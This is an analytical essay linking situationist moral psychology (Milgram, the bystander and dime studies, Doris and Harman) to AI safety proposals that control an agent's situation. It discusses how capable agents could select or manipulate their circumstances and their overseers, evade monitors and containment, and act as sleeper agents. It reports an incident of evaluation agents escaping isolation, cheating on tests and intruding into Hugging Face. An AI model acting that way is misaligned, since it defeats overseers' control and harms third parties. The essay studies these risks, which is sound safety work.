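# Capable agents that choose and reshape their own situations

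## Situationism and its use in AI safety

Situationism is the view that people's situations usually explain their conduct better than broad character traits do. Someone's situation here means their options, information and incentives, and the people around them. The view grew out of social psychology in the 1960s and 1970s, when experimenters repeatedly found that small changes in circumstances produced large changes in behaviour. Around 2000, the philosophers John Doris and Gilbert Harman used those findings to argue against the Aristotelian view that a virtuous person acts well in almost any situation.

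Like situationism, some proposals in AI safety focus on an agent's situation more than its character. Developers cannot yet be sure of giving an AI system a good character, or of recognising one, so these proposals focus on controlling what the system can reach, what it stands to gain or lose, and who checks its work. But a highly capable agent may affect which situations it ends up in and change them, including by influencing the people who oversee it. How much of the approach still works for such an agent depends partly on what the research behind situationism established, which is less than its slogans suggest.

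### Broad traits and the experiments

When we call someone compassionate, we are predicting how they will behave. Doris (1998) made this prediction explicit in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*: if a person has a virtue, they will act accordingly in circumstances that call for it, with a probability markedly above chance. He called a trait "robust" if the person still acts on it when the situation discourages doing so.

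The full view of character that Doris attacked has three parts: consistency, stability and evaluative integration, as listed in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his later book. Consistency means showing a trait across very different circumstances that call for it. Stability, which Doris did not dispute, means showing it repeatedly in similar circumstances. Evaluative integration means that good traits tend to come with other good traits, so that an honest person is more likely to be kind than callous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) uses temperance as its example. Someone who eats moderately at restaurants every week has shown stability, but consistency would also require moderation with drink, with sex and when eating alone at home.

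Most of the evidence for situationism concerns whether people help others. In 1972 the psychologists Isen and Levin left a dime in a public phone's coin-return slot for some callers to find. As each caller left, a woman working for the psychologists dropped a folder of papers in the caller's path. Of the 16 callers who found a dime, 14 stopped to help, compared with one of the 25 who found nothing. A year later Darley and Batson had students at Princeton Theological Seminary walk to another building to give a short talk, passing someone slumped in a doorway. Among students who thought they were early, 63% helped, compared with 45% of those on time and 10% of those running late.

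Other people's inaction had an effect at least as large. Latané and Darley let artificial smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of 24 students who sat alone, 18 reported it within four minutes, compared with one of 10 who each sat with two actors ignoring the smoke. The experimenters also put three real subjects in the room together. If each had acted as people do alone, someone would have reported the smoke 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³), but someone did in only 38% of groups. In a related experiment, students heard a crash behind a curtain and then a woman crying out in pain. Of those waiting alone, 70% offered help, compared with 7% of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. Doris reviews these studies in *Moral Character, Moral Behavior*, a chapter of his 2002 book.

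In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter told subjects to give what they took to be ever stronger electric shocks to a person in another room for each wrong answer on a test. In a standard version, the average subject went up to 360 volts, and 65% went all the way to 450 despite screams and pleas to stop. When Milgram asked people to predict the results, on average they expected to stop at around 150 volts themselves, none expected to pass 300, and they thought that at most 1 or 2% of others would reach the maximum. Obedience was no more robust than compassion. When two authorities gave contradictory orders at 150 volts, subjects stopped there or one step later.

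These results don't show that people are callous, since callers who found a dime mostly helped, and so did students who were waiting alone. Doris and Harman argued against compassion as a broad trait because helping depended on things as trivial as a dime or a few minutes' lateness, which should not sway a robust disposition to help someone in trouble. It is also unlikely that the compassionate callers just happened to be the ones who found dimes. But Doris concedes that Isen and Levin gave nobody a personality test, so their study did not directly measure how the helpers differed from the rest.

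In *Lack of Character*, Doris (2002) summarized his conclusion as "people typically lack character," which he called a crude way to put it. He does think people have "local" traits, meaning dispositions that hold in one narrow kind of situation. Someone might reliably help with dropped papers after finding a dime, and reliably walk past if they hadn't found one. Someone else might be honest at work and not at home. An observer who knew enough of a person's local traits could predict their behavior fairly well, but not by using broad terms like "honest" or "brave". Since most people's weeks are much alike, their behavior can look consistent even if they have no robust traits.

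Some of the psychology has held up better than the rest. Very few psychologists today would accept the claims situationists made at the movement's height, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The dime study had replication problems, although many other studies of mood and helping found a similar pattern. The bystander results also look different outside the laboratory. A 2019 study by Philpot and colleagues examined 219 security-camera recordings of public aggression in three countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them. But the average incident had about 16 bystanders and fewer than four interveners, so most bystanders still did not intervene.

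Philosophers also objected. Many Aristotelians replied that virtue is rare, as Aristotle himself thought, so it is no surprise when ordinary people fail a test of it. Doris answered that a virtue almost nobody has is a poor guide to how actual people develop. Harman later weakened his claim. The PhilArchive abstract of his 1999 paper denies that there is evidence for character traits in the relevant sense, while *Skepticism about Character Traits* (Harman 2009) claims only that the experiments undermine confidence that such traits obviously exist.

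A more important objection for engineering comes from the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, who found that Doris never satisfactorily explains what counts as a situation. Doris treats friendship and family ties as situations, for instance, so even steady kindness towards friends counts as evidence for situationism. This vagueness may be tolerable in philosophy, but someone who promises to control an AI system's situation has to say what is in it, and whether the system's overseers are part of it.

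Two modest lessons from situationism seem safe to keep. Good conduct in one setting is weak evidence about conduct in a rather different one, and features of a setting that look trivial can greatly affect conduct.

### The dinner invitation

Doris used an example to draw a practical lesson from this. A colleague you have long flirted with invites you to dinner, with fine wine, while your spouse is out of town. You sincerely value fidelity. If you think of yourself as a person of good character, you may see no cause for concern and go. But if you have taken Milgram's results to heart, you decline because you doubt that your values will still guide your behavior once you are there.

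This is good advice because it applies at the time of the invitation, when declining by phone is easy. Doris calls that a "cool" context, one in which even people who are very sensitive to their situations can act on what they value. If things go wrong later, accepting the invitation was a bigger mistake than weakness of will after dinner. So people have a duty to think ahead about the situations they enter, as well as duties to act well in them. Copying a perfectly virtuous person would not help, because she could go to the dinner without risk, though she would advise you to stay at home.

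Situation management means choosing or arranging situations in advance so that good conduct becomes more likely. Doris acknowledges its limits. People who know about Milgram's experiment will probably resist a close copy of it, but they may not recognise the same pressure in a seminar or a business meeting, and a dangerous feature of a situation can look as innocent as an empty coin slot. The philosopher Pauline Kleingeld also objects that managing one's situations well already requires character.

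Harman similarly recommended that societies put less effort into moral education and character building, and more into arranging institutions so that people do not end up in situations where they will act badly. Doris's guest arranges her own evening, but under Harman's proposal somebody else arranges the situation, and the person whose conduct is at stake need not agree to it or even know. AI safety has mostly adopted Harman's version.

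### The same idea as a safety proposal

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asks how designers could stop a capable, planning AI system from seeking power in unintended ways. He divides the problem into giving the system objectives that cause no such behaviour on some set of inputs, X, and ensuring that it only receives inputs in X. The larger X is, the less designers need to restrict the inputs, and a system that was safe on every physically possible input would need no restriction. Carlsmith calls a system "practically" aligned if it avoids misaligned behaviour on the inputs it will actually receive. Doris's notion of a local trait describes this approach fairly well, since the system may behave as intended on X but not elsewhere, and designers plan to keep it within X.

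Designers can try to control a system's objectives, its capabilities or its circumstances. Controlling objectives means getting the system to pursue the right things. This is hard because developers train on measurable stand-ins for what they want, and because a system can score well in training while pursuing something else. Controlling capabilities means keeping the system weak or specialised so that, for example, it can do one kind of medical research but cannot hack computers or run a persuasion campaign.

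The situationist part is controlling the system's circumstances, which Carlsmith divides into options and incentives. Options are what the system could do if it tried. For example, a system on a computer without internet access can't do certain kinds of hacking. Incentives affect which of the available options make sense given the system's goals. It might be able to lie, for example, but not do so because it expects its overseers to catch it and expects to be worse off as a result.

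Carlsmith's example is a contractor called Bob. Bob and his employer each want money for themselves, which need not be a problem. The employer pays Bob for the work and keeps him away from the company bank account, and the law gives Bob further reasons not to steal. None of this requires finding out whether Bob is honest. But the arrangement depends on the limits of Bob's abilities. If he were a better hacker, he might get into the account without anyone noticing, and if he were better at avoiding detection, the law would deter him less. Controls of this kind on AI systems therefore have to improve as the systems do, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. Carlsmith thinks all three approaches face problems and that some mix of them might work, and he is not a situationist about AI himself.

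Situationist safety is the project of making AI systems behave well by designing their situations, with little reliance on their character. Much of its appeal is that it seems to avoid the hard problem of diagnosing a system's character. A system with bad objectives may have reasons to look good during testing, so a clean test record is limited evidence of good character. That matters less if the system has no way to do damage.

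The newest work in this vein concerns groups of agents. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) argues that researchers should study the rules that turn individual agents' actions into collective outcomes, because the same population can produce very different results under different rules. He proposes experiments in which matched populations of AI agents work under different institutions, a design similar to the dime study's, except that it varies the rules instead of whether someone finds a dime.

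One of Törnberg's examples is a scientific journal for AI agents in which the people or organisations running them earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them to submit papers. The scheme relies on the operator's wish to publish rather than on the agent's conscientiousness. Törnberg acknowledges that it could also encourage superficial reviews and collusion, and suggests that the reviews be reviewed too. *Governance by Design* (2026) likewise sets out an institutional architecture for societies of agents across the internet, but leaves more room for agents to internalise norms and carry them from one context to another.

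Situation and character are harder to separate in practice than these proposals suggest, because any incentive depends on the agent caring about what is offered. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) starts from the idea that people could pay misaligned AI agents to cooperate. The payment is meant for agents that strongly prefer a sure gain to a gamble, so the researchers try to train that preference into the model's character.

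### Who sets the situation

Situationist safety in its simple form assumes that the designer sets the situation and the agent only responds to it. The classic experiments worked this way. Isen and Levin decided who would find a dime, and the callers could only react. Some current proposals make the same assumption. In the framework of *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), the graph of rules and sanctions stays fixed while agents move through it.

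Situationists knew that people outside the laboratory influence what happens to them. In a passage quoted by the newsletter Nonzero, the psychologists Ross and Nisbett wrote that clergy and criminals "place themselves, and are placed by others" in very different situations, which then keep them acting like clergy and like criminals. In 1987 the personality psychologist David Buss named three ways people influence their situations: selection, evocation and manipulation.

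Selection is an agent's choice to enter, avoid or leave a situation. The guest in Doris's example does this when she turns down the dinner. An AI system would do it if it behaved well in a test to look aligned, so that it would be deployed and leave the test. Carlsmith raises this possibility for systems with long-term objectives.

Evocation is an agent's unintended effect on how others around it behave. For example, a suspicious manager makes the staff guarded, and then works among guarded people. A less clear-cut example involves AI. Törnberg points to evidence that AI is raising scientific output and putting growing pressure on peer review, presumably without any system intending to. If overloaded reviewers read less carefully, agents that submit papers will face weaker scrutiny that they helped cause.

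Manipulation, in Buss's sense, is deliberately changing a situation or the people in it, and it can be done honestly. The guest would be manipulating her situation if she accepted the dinner on condition that two other colleagues came along. AI agents have gone much further in changing their situations. In July 2026 OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents in internal cybersecurity evaluations and intended each to work in isolation. The agents ended that isolation by finding an unauthorised channel, over which they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. By Törnberg's account, they organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluations, and about 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information about the evaluation system.

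Critics of situationist safety argue that designers cannot take a situation for granted once the agent inside it can select, provoke and alter its circumstances, so safety has to rest on the agent's character after all. Defenders reply that designers can expect such attempts and build controls that hold against them. Others would shape one part of the agent's dispositions, what it wants to do to its situation, so that it has no reason to tamper with the controls or the overseers.

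## The objection that capable agents help set their own situations

The critics' argument is easier to judge one step at a time. Writers put it in different ways, but most versions fit this outline:

1. Developers have seen an agent behave well only in situations of certain kinds.
2. Once at work, a capable agent influences which kinds of situation it meets.
3. That influence grows as the agent becomes more capable.
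4. Overseers, meaning the people and systems that check the agent and can correct or stop it, are part of its situation, so its influence can reach them too.
5. Good conduct in situations that developers fixed is therefore weaker evidence about the agent's conduct at work, and it weakens further as the agent becomes more capable.

Premises 1 to 3 are empirical, and any of them could be false of a particular system. Premise 4 is partly a matter of definition, since an agent's situation includes the people around it, but how much the agent can influence them is also empirical. The last step is an inference.

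The inference also depends on a premise missing from the outline, that the agent behaves differently in different kinds of situation. If it behaved equally well in all of them, letting it choose its own situations would make nobody less safe. Situationists insist that conduct varies in this way, so the objection uses their main finding against a policy they inspired.

### What the tests cover

Safety testers usually assume that an agent's behaviour under evaluation is informative about its behaviour in deployment. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) calls this a stationarity assumption, meaning that interactions in the two settings have to be similar enough to bring out the same behaviour. If they aren't, a clean test record could come from an agent that behaves well everywhere or from one that behaves well only in tests. Researchers have built models of the second kind, called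 sleeper agents, that behave harmfully only after a specific cue.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that many popular tests resemble deployment less than their names suggest. One benchmark tells a language model that it is a babysitter and offers it two actions, keeping the child safe or exposing the child to something potentially lethal. A tester who uses the answer to predict how an AI agent will behave has to assume that the model's answers carry over to its conduct once software gives it tools, memory and the ability to act, and that its conduct carries over from one real situation to another.

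Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young mainly challenge the inference from how a model answers in chat to how it behaves as an agent. They cite Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found that models which usually refuse harmful requests in chat often carry them out when running as agents, even without any trick to get round their training. MacDiarmid and colleagues applied standard safety training to a misaligned model and got good behaviour in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call this evidence preliminary and treat the question as open.

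Their remedy is to put agents in realistic settings where they have real opportunities to misbehave. That would make premise 1 less damaging, because developers would have seen the agent in more kinds of situation. But some situations exist only because of what the agent did earlier, and a test includes those only if it runs long enough and gives the agent enough freedom for them to arise. Developers also can't list the relevant settings in advance, because they don't control most of the software that other companies wrap around their models.

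### From affecting a situation to choosing its kind

An agent works in a loop, acting and then acting again on the result. Each round changes the environment and what the agent has in memory, which is why Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe the states of both as path-dependent. An agent that emails a supplier on Monday has to deal on Tuesday with a reply that no tester wrote.

In this sense premise 2 is true of nearly every agent, but it isn't very worrying, because an action like emailing a supplier doesn't switch off a monitor. The objection works only if the agent can influence the features that designers rely on, such as whether anyone is checking. Agents can do this as well. AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the OpenAI models behind the Hugging Face intrusion escaped containment to try to cheat on a test.

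Some writers doubt that this influence will ever become large. *Superintelligence 13*, part of a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, quotes two of them. Brian Clegg, reviewing the book, thought Bostrom had neglected simple ways of cutting an AI's power, if necessary by shutting down the power station that supplies it. Kevin Kelly thought it highly improbable that engineers would build an AI that nobody could alter, and expected people to keep correcting AI systems' mistakes as they appeared.

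Both dispute how far an agent's influence grows before people step in, but neither really disputes that it grows with capability. Clegg's example also involves a concession, since overseers who have to black out a region to stop one system have already lost their less drastic options. Later events have weakened Kelly's supporting observation that no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted.

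### The nearest unblocked strategy

The "nearest unblocked strategy" argument is one explanation of why a more capable agent might use its influence in ways its designers dislike, even if they keep forbidding the bad uses. Suppose an agent searches for the plan that best serves its objective and finds plan X. If the designers forbid X, the search returns the best remaining plan, which is often a close variant of X that the ban doesn't cover.

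*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, illustrates this with a story about an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. With more computing power, it works out that it could give people heroin. The programmers add a large penalty for that, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the prohibited list, and it starts planning research into a drug that isn't on the list. When they penalise it for forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone, it considers building a separate machine to do so, then paying humans to do so, then running an advertising campaign to get people to take heroin voluntarily. After each patch, the AI looks fine until the next gain in capability widens its options. Eventually it becomes capable enough to stop the programmers from editing it further.

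*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains why the replacement plan is likely to be bad. The agent was attempting the forbidden behaviour, so that behaviour probably scored highly by the agent's own measure. Plans that closely resemble it will often score nearly as well.

The argument applies only if three conditions hold. First, the agent must choose actions for their consequences, or at least run a search in which a substitute can meet the same criterion. Second, the domain must have too many options for designers to list everything near X. In noughts and crosses, they could forbid the centre square and check that no other square serves the same purpose, but nobody can check every chemical or every way of persuading someone. Third, designers must lack an exact statement of what they want. Chess programmers have one, because a program can recognise checkmate, so they don't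 need to forbid bad moves one at a time.

Arbital compares this to how people respond to laws. When people expect no penalty for obeying the letter of a law and ignoring its spirit, a ban on a profitable practice often leads them to adopt a new one that is barely legal.

The drug story is about penalties that programmers write into an objective. Situationist safety mostly changes the agent's surroundings, but the same logic applies fairly directly. Cutting off internet access blocks some routes to a goal without changing the goal, so an agent that can't download a file may ask a colleague to send it. Arbital recommends that designers list the plans an AI may use instead of the ones it may not. Designers of situations can do this too, for example by giving an agent three approved tools and no general access to a computer. This makes the agent's domain less rich, which weakens one of the argument's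 preconditions, but it usually also makes the agent less useful.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied beneath the article that maximising something while ruling out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties looked "totally doomed", so he expected reasonable developers to build something else. In the exchange that followed, the proposed crux was whether advanced agents would maximise anything over a rich space of options. Language-model agents don't fully fit either expectation, because nobody writes their goals down as an explicit function, but developers train them partly by rewarding whatever completes the task.

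### Overseers as something the agent can change

In Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), Bostrom says that a superintelligence might trick its human gatekeepers into letting it out, and that human beings are not secure systems. Overseers may also change without the agent planning it. A reviewer who has approved four hundred good pieces of work will probably read the next one faster. The designers' records still list that situation as supervised, although the supervision is weaker than it was.

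A small dispute over Bostrom's book shows how hard it is to find an overseer, or even a standard, that a capable agent can't affect. Ernest Davis, a critic of the book, proposed telling a superintelligent AI to do nothing that a chosen group of admirable people would have seriously disapproved of. He specified dead people because he expected Bostrom to object that the AI would manipulate the preferences of living ones. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 20*, another part of the reading-group guide, one reader pointed out that if the instruction identified these people by the books about them, the AI could rewrite the books. Another replied that designers could avoid this by making the AI care about the people themselves rather than whatever record it consults.

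Davis and his first critic both looked for something in the AI's surroundings that it could not alter. The last reply is instead a claim about what the AI cares about. Much of the wider debate also shifts toward what the AI cares about.

### The omnipotence test and the genie

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, gave the objection its most demanding form in *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016). He asks designers to suppose that their AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome directly. He argues that if its code would then lead to disaster, they should treat that as a bug, however unlikely the AI is to gain such abilities. He compares this to NASA finding that a certain alignment of four planets would crash its software and blow up a rocket's engines. Engineers would fix the software even if no such alignment were due for a hundred years,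 because the failure would show that they had handled some general case wrongly.

An AI can pass the test by failing safely, for instance by stopping to ask its users, even if it wouldn't use unlimited power well. Yudkowsky contrasts two designs. In one, programmers watch for unexpected gains in power and press a pause button, which works only if the gains come slowly enough for people to react. In the other, the AI detects when it has gained a new capability and pauses until a programmer approves its use.

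An omnipotent agent would control its whole situation, so the situation could not provide any safety. Imagining such an agent is therefore a good way to find out how much a safety argument depends on the situation rather than on the agent itself. Designed situations still have value, and Yudkowsky would use them. Having designed an agent that does not want unapproved contact with the outside world, he would still put its hardware in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. He calls this a secondary line of defence, in keeping with his non-adversarial principle that designers shouldn't build something that tries to hurt them and then try to stop it.

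Christiano was not convinced. In a discussion attached to Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, which carries the same text, he considered a system with many parts, or a world with many AI systems, in which one became omniscient and the others did not. He wrote that safety even in that case would be nice to have, but that he didn't expect huge differences in power to arise without the other AI systems noticing. He argued that if designers can say fairly precisely how large a difference their controls can handle, pointing out that a larger one would defeat them is not very compelling. The reply was that the system should then detect when one part gets too far ahead, and either limit that part or shut itself down.

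Most engineering works the way Christiano describes. A bridge has a load limit, and engineers don't consider it a flaw that an infinite weight would break it. But engineers can weigh a lorry, while Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can be extremely confident of an upper limit on an advanced agent's power. Unlike a lorry, an agent could also search for the weakest part of the system.

Bostrom's version is less absolute. He divides ways of controlling a superintelligence into capability control, which limits what it can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. *Superintelligence 13* includes under capability control confining the AI, limiting its abilities or information, setting tripwires that shut it down if it crosses some boundary, and "incentive methods", which arrange the AI's environment so that cooperating serves its interests. Bostrom's category therefore covers most of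 what situationist safety relies on. He concludes in *Superintelligence* that capability control is at best temporary and auxiliary, and that people will have to master motivation selection unless they mean to keep a superintelligence confined forever.

He put it more strongly in 2015, when he said that people could not expect to keep such a genie "locked up in its bottle forever, or even for a short time". But in the same remarks he allowed that limits could be useful early in development.

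There are two reasons for calling these controls temporary. The first, which is the objection at issue here, is that a capable AI may get round them. The second is competition between developers, which would matter even if confinement were perfect. *Superintelligence 13* observes that confinement, limits and tripwires seem to stall a superintelligence without letting anyone safely use its full capacity, so a less careful developer's unrestrained AI may overtake it. The guide adds that this view may be too pessimistic, because a controlled AI might be almost as useful as an uncontrolled one that shares its users' goals, or might at least help people reach a more stable position.

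A more recent statement, from an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is quoted in *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies*. It calls the period before an AI is able to kill everyone "Before" and the period when it is able "After". Developers have to align the AI Before, and the alignment has to hold After. This is a severe case of premise 1, because developers who miss an ordinary kind of situation can add it to their tests, but they can't safely test whether an AI would kill everyone by giving it a real chance to.

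### An invented example

Some arithmetic helps to show how much depends on the agent. All the numbers here are invented. An agent misbehaves in 0.1% of supervised situations and 20% of unsupervised ones, and its designers make sure that 99% of its situations are supervised. Its overall rate of misconduct is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20% = 0.299%,

or about 0.3%. Two thirds of that comes from the 1% of situations that nobody supervises.

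Now let the agent set a share c of its own situations, and let q be the probability that it picks the unsupervised kind when it does. The designers set the rest in the same proportions as before. The share of situations that are unsupervised becomes

u = 0.01 × (1 − c) + c × q = 0.01 + c × (q − 0.01).

Every situation carries at least a 0.1% rate of misconduct, and an unsupervised one adds another 19.9 percentage points. So the overall rate is 0.1% + 19.9% × u, which works out as

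rate = 0.299% + 19.9% × c × (q − 0.01).

The first term is the rate the designers started with, and the second is the agent's effect on it.

| Share the agent sets (c) | Chance it picks unsupervised (q) | Overall misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0.30% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.24% |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.30% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.2% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 6.1% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10% |

For any given q, doubling c doubles the change from the starting rate, but the direction of the change depends only on q. Misconduct rises if the agent picks unsupervised situations more often than the designers' rate of 1%, and falls if it picks them less often. In the second case, giving the agent more control makes things safer. The possible harm is much larger than the possible benefit, because the misconduct rate can fall only to 0.1% but can rise to 20%.

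When c is 0.3 and q is 0.5, supervising every situation the designers still control only lowers the rate from 3.2% to 3.1%. Cutting the agent's share to 0.03 lowers it to 0.6%. Getting the agent to stop picking unsupervised situations lowers it to about 0.24%, and reducing its misbehavior in unsupervised situations from 20% to 2% lowers it to 0.4%. The main positions in the debate differ largely over which of these factors developers can change and measure. An auditor who always tests the agent in the original mix, with 99% of situations supervised, will report 0.3% in all of these cases except the one in which the agent's unsupervised conduct improves.

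The model applies the 20% figure to every unsupervised situation, regardless of who chose it, but an agent that avoids supervision to do something in particular will presumably misbehave more often in the situations it chooses. If it misbehaved in 60% of the unsupervised situations it picked, the overall rate would be about 9%. However, an agent may have a high q for a harmless reason, such as preferring unsupervised work because approvals are slow. The model also holds c fixed, although one unsupervised hour might be enough for an agent to increase its share of control from then on.

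### When nobody is choosing anything

An agent can also end up in unfamiliar situations by accident. The clearest mathematics on this comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert's recorded actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that a learner can copy well in the situations its expert met, but a mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went. A program that learned to steer from a good driver may have few examples of what to do at the edge of the track, so one mistake leads to others.

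A learner that errs with probability ε in the expert's situations would make about Tε errors over T steps if its errors had no effect on what came next. When they do have an effect, the proven limit is T²ε errors, and in some problems the number does grow with the square of T. Ross and colleagues give a formula for one such case, a program that predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. In training it always receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last prediction. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, Tε is 0.1 errors, while their formula gives about 4.7.

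They also offer a remedy in which the learner acts, the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action, and the learner retrains on all the examples collected so far. After enough rounds, its errors grow in proportion to T, as long as the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes with few further errors. The method beat earlier ones at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. Examples from situations the learner itself brought about helped it more than extra examples from the expert's situations.

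Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that the original method, pure copying, can keep the learner's shortfall growing no faster than in proportion to T, without interactive labelling, under four conditions. The expert must always do the same thing in the same circumstances, and the learner must be capable in principle of matching it exactly. The learner must also use one policy throughout, not a separate one for each step, and training must penalise it according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. If the expert acts partly at random, growth with the square of T is sometimes unavoidable. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner did not fall further behind its expert on longer tasks, after Foster and colleagues adjusted the scores for length.

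So a learner that moves from fixed situations to ones of its own making may do much worse or only slightly worse, depending on the learner and its task. Language models have some of the same trouble. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite findings that they become less reliable over long interactions, perhaps partly because errors in their earlier responses make further errors more likely. But the results on imitation learning assume that the learner faces the same environment in training and in use, so they are no reassurance about an agent that can recognise a test and behave differently in it.

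### A strong conclusion and a weak one

People draw two conclusions from the objection. The strong one is that designing situations fails, so safety has to rest on the agent's character. The weak one is that the guarantees from designed situations also depend on an assumption about what the agent will do to its situation.

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology reconstruction of the book's central argument, shows how someone might reach the strong conclusion by elimination. The argument is that developers can control an intelligent system by containing its capabilities or by selecting its motivations, and that containment is ineffective, so they need to shape its values. But if containment becomes less effective over time, which is closer to Bostrom's wording, it follows only that developers will eventually need something more, and they might still need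 containment too.

In the invented example, the strong conclusion requires that c stays large whatever designers do, that q is well above 1%, and that the agent behaves badly in the situations it picks. The numbered premises support only part of this. They include the claim that c rises with capability, but they don't specify q. A very capable agent that noticed a gap in its monitoring might report it. The nearest unblocked strategy argument gives a reason to expect a high q, but only for agents pursuing a goal that supervision interferes with.

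Human institutions are also evidence against the strong conclusion. *Superintelligence 13* describes the economist Robin Hanson's view that people trust their neighbours because they share institutions that keep the peace, not because they are confident of sharing the same values. He would rely on the same institutions for AI systems. People choose where they live and whom they deal with, and sometimes bribe officials, but the institutions mostly survive. However, these institutions developed among people of roughly similar abilities, and the objection is about agents whose abilities may be very different.

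The weak conclusion requires only that the agent has some influence over the relevant features of its situation and behaves differently depending on them. If a developer then reports a misconduct rate of 0.3% from fixed tests, we can conclude nothing definite about the rate in use without some information about c and q. The objection also applies to Carlsmith's proposal to keep a system within the set of inputs on which it behaves well, because the proposal assumes that the system will not move itself outside that set.

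Developers can support the missing premise by showing that the agent can't change the relevant features or that it won't try. Capability tests can show the first, but their results go out of date as agents improve. Showing the second requires evidence about the agent's disposition, though this disposition can be much narrower than good character. For example, an agent might never tamper with its monitoring but still lie to customers.

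## Whether managing situations already takes character

To follow Doris's advice about the dinner, a guest has to notice that the invitation is risky, care enough to refuse, and do the same next month when the risk looks different. In *Consistent egoists and situation managers*, Kleingeld (2015) argues that anyone who reliably does this has the kind of trait that situationists call rare. If she is right, situationists can't recommend situation management without giving up much of their main claim. A similar problem arises for AI agents that choose their own situations, including agents that choose dangerous ones.

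### What a situation manager needs

Kleingeld accepts that situation management works but objects that situationists can't explain how anybody does it. People who manage their situations need moral judgment, because they won't rearrange their lives unless they think it matters how they behave. That judgment must also be able to motivate them, and Doris presumably hopes that it will motivate his readers. Finally, they need a stable, robust and broad disposition to manage their situations.

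Someone who manages her own situations needs a broad disposition, even if she only wants to behave better at office parties. She has to learn some psychology, choose parties as the thing to work on, carry out a plan and watch how it goes, and these are different activities in different settings. Her disposition also has to be robust, because she can't rely on a supportive environment that she hasn't built yet.

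In their 2010 chapter "Character", the philosophers Maria Merritt, John Doris and Gilbert Harman attributed much of human conduct to "depersonalized response tendencies", which situations trigger largely regardless of what people value. Kleingeld argues that this view faces a bootstrapping problem. If people's conduct mostly lacks intentional direction, they would need intentional direction to fix it. And if they mostly fail to act on their moral norms, they would have to act on those norms to arrange the situations that are supposed to help them do so.

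Situationists can reply that people manage their situations in a "cool hour", away from temptation. Kleingeld doubts that situationists can exempt the cool hour from their own thesis. She also doubts that people can foresee enough to prepare. Hardly anyone prepares for an invitation like the one in Doris's example, and nobody knows whether to prepare differently for sunny days. She adds that the guest has to judge the risk and refuse while the colleague is on the phone, so the call may already be fairly tempting. If the guest refuses and stays faithful, Kleingeld argues, her own choice of situation deserves part of the credit.

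The point about foresight seems the hardest to answer. The point about exemption is weaker, because a calm moment is also a situation, and situationists can say that people's values guide them better in some situations than in others. A few calm decisions can also spare people many harder ones. A gambler who moves to a town without a casino has to act well once, which is much easier than acting well every evening.

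The philosophers Rodgers and Warmke made a parallel argument, also in 2015. They see a tension between Doris's claim that people lack broad traits and his advice that people deliberate about their situations instead of trusting their character. Their example is Gwenda, who thinks about moral choices in terms of situations 60% of the time, and picks the morally safer situation 60% of the time. If Doris's advice is practical, ordinary people must be able to do at least this well. But someone who does this at work, among friends and in her marriage seems to have a broad and stable disposition. Rodgers and Warmke compare this disposition to Aristotle's practical wisdom, and ask Doris to explain how it differs from the traits he rejects.

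They set the bar low to be fair to Doris, but this also makes their argument easier for him to answer. Someone who chose between two invitations by tossing a coin would pick the safer one half the time, so 60% is hardly the marked improvement on chance that Doris demands of a virtue. A rate of 60% is also too low when a single lapse does the damage. If Gwenda receives ten dangerous invitations and has a 60% chance of declining each, her chance of declining all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

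*Identifying and Defending the Hard Core of Virtue Ethics* (Alfano 2013) distinguishes high-fidelity virtues, such as honesty and marital fidelity, which require near-perfect consistency, from low-fidelity virtues, such as generosity, which require only that someone do much better than they would without the virtue. Situationists can easily accept that many people manage their situations in a low-fidelity way. Kleingeld's argument is strongest when situation management has to substitute for a high-fidelity virtue, as in Doris's own example.

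### Skills, narrow traits and institutions

Situationists could reply that choosing situations is a skill. People can clearly learn skills, and a person can be very good at chess without having any particular character. *Situationism, Moral Improvement, and Moral Responsibility*, a chapter Doris co-wrote, discusses this comparison with skill. It is cautious about how far people can improve, because any one intervention will probably have a small effect in a limited domain.

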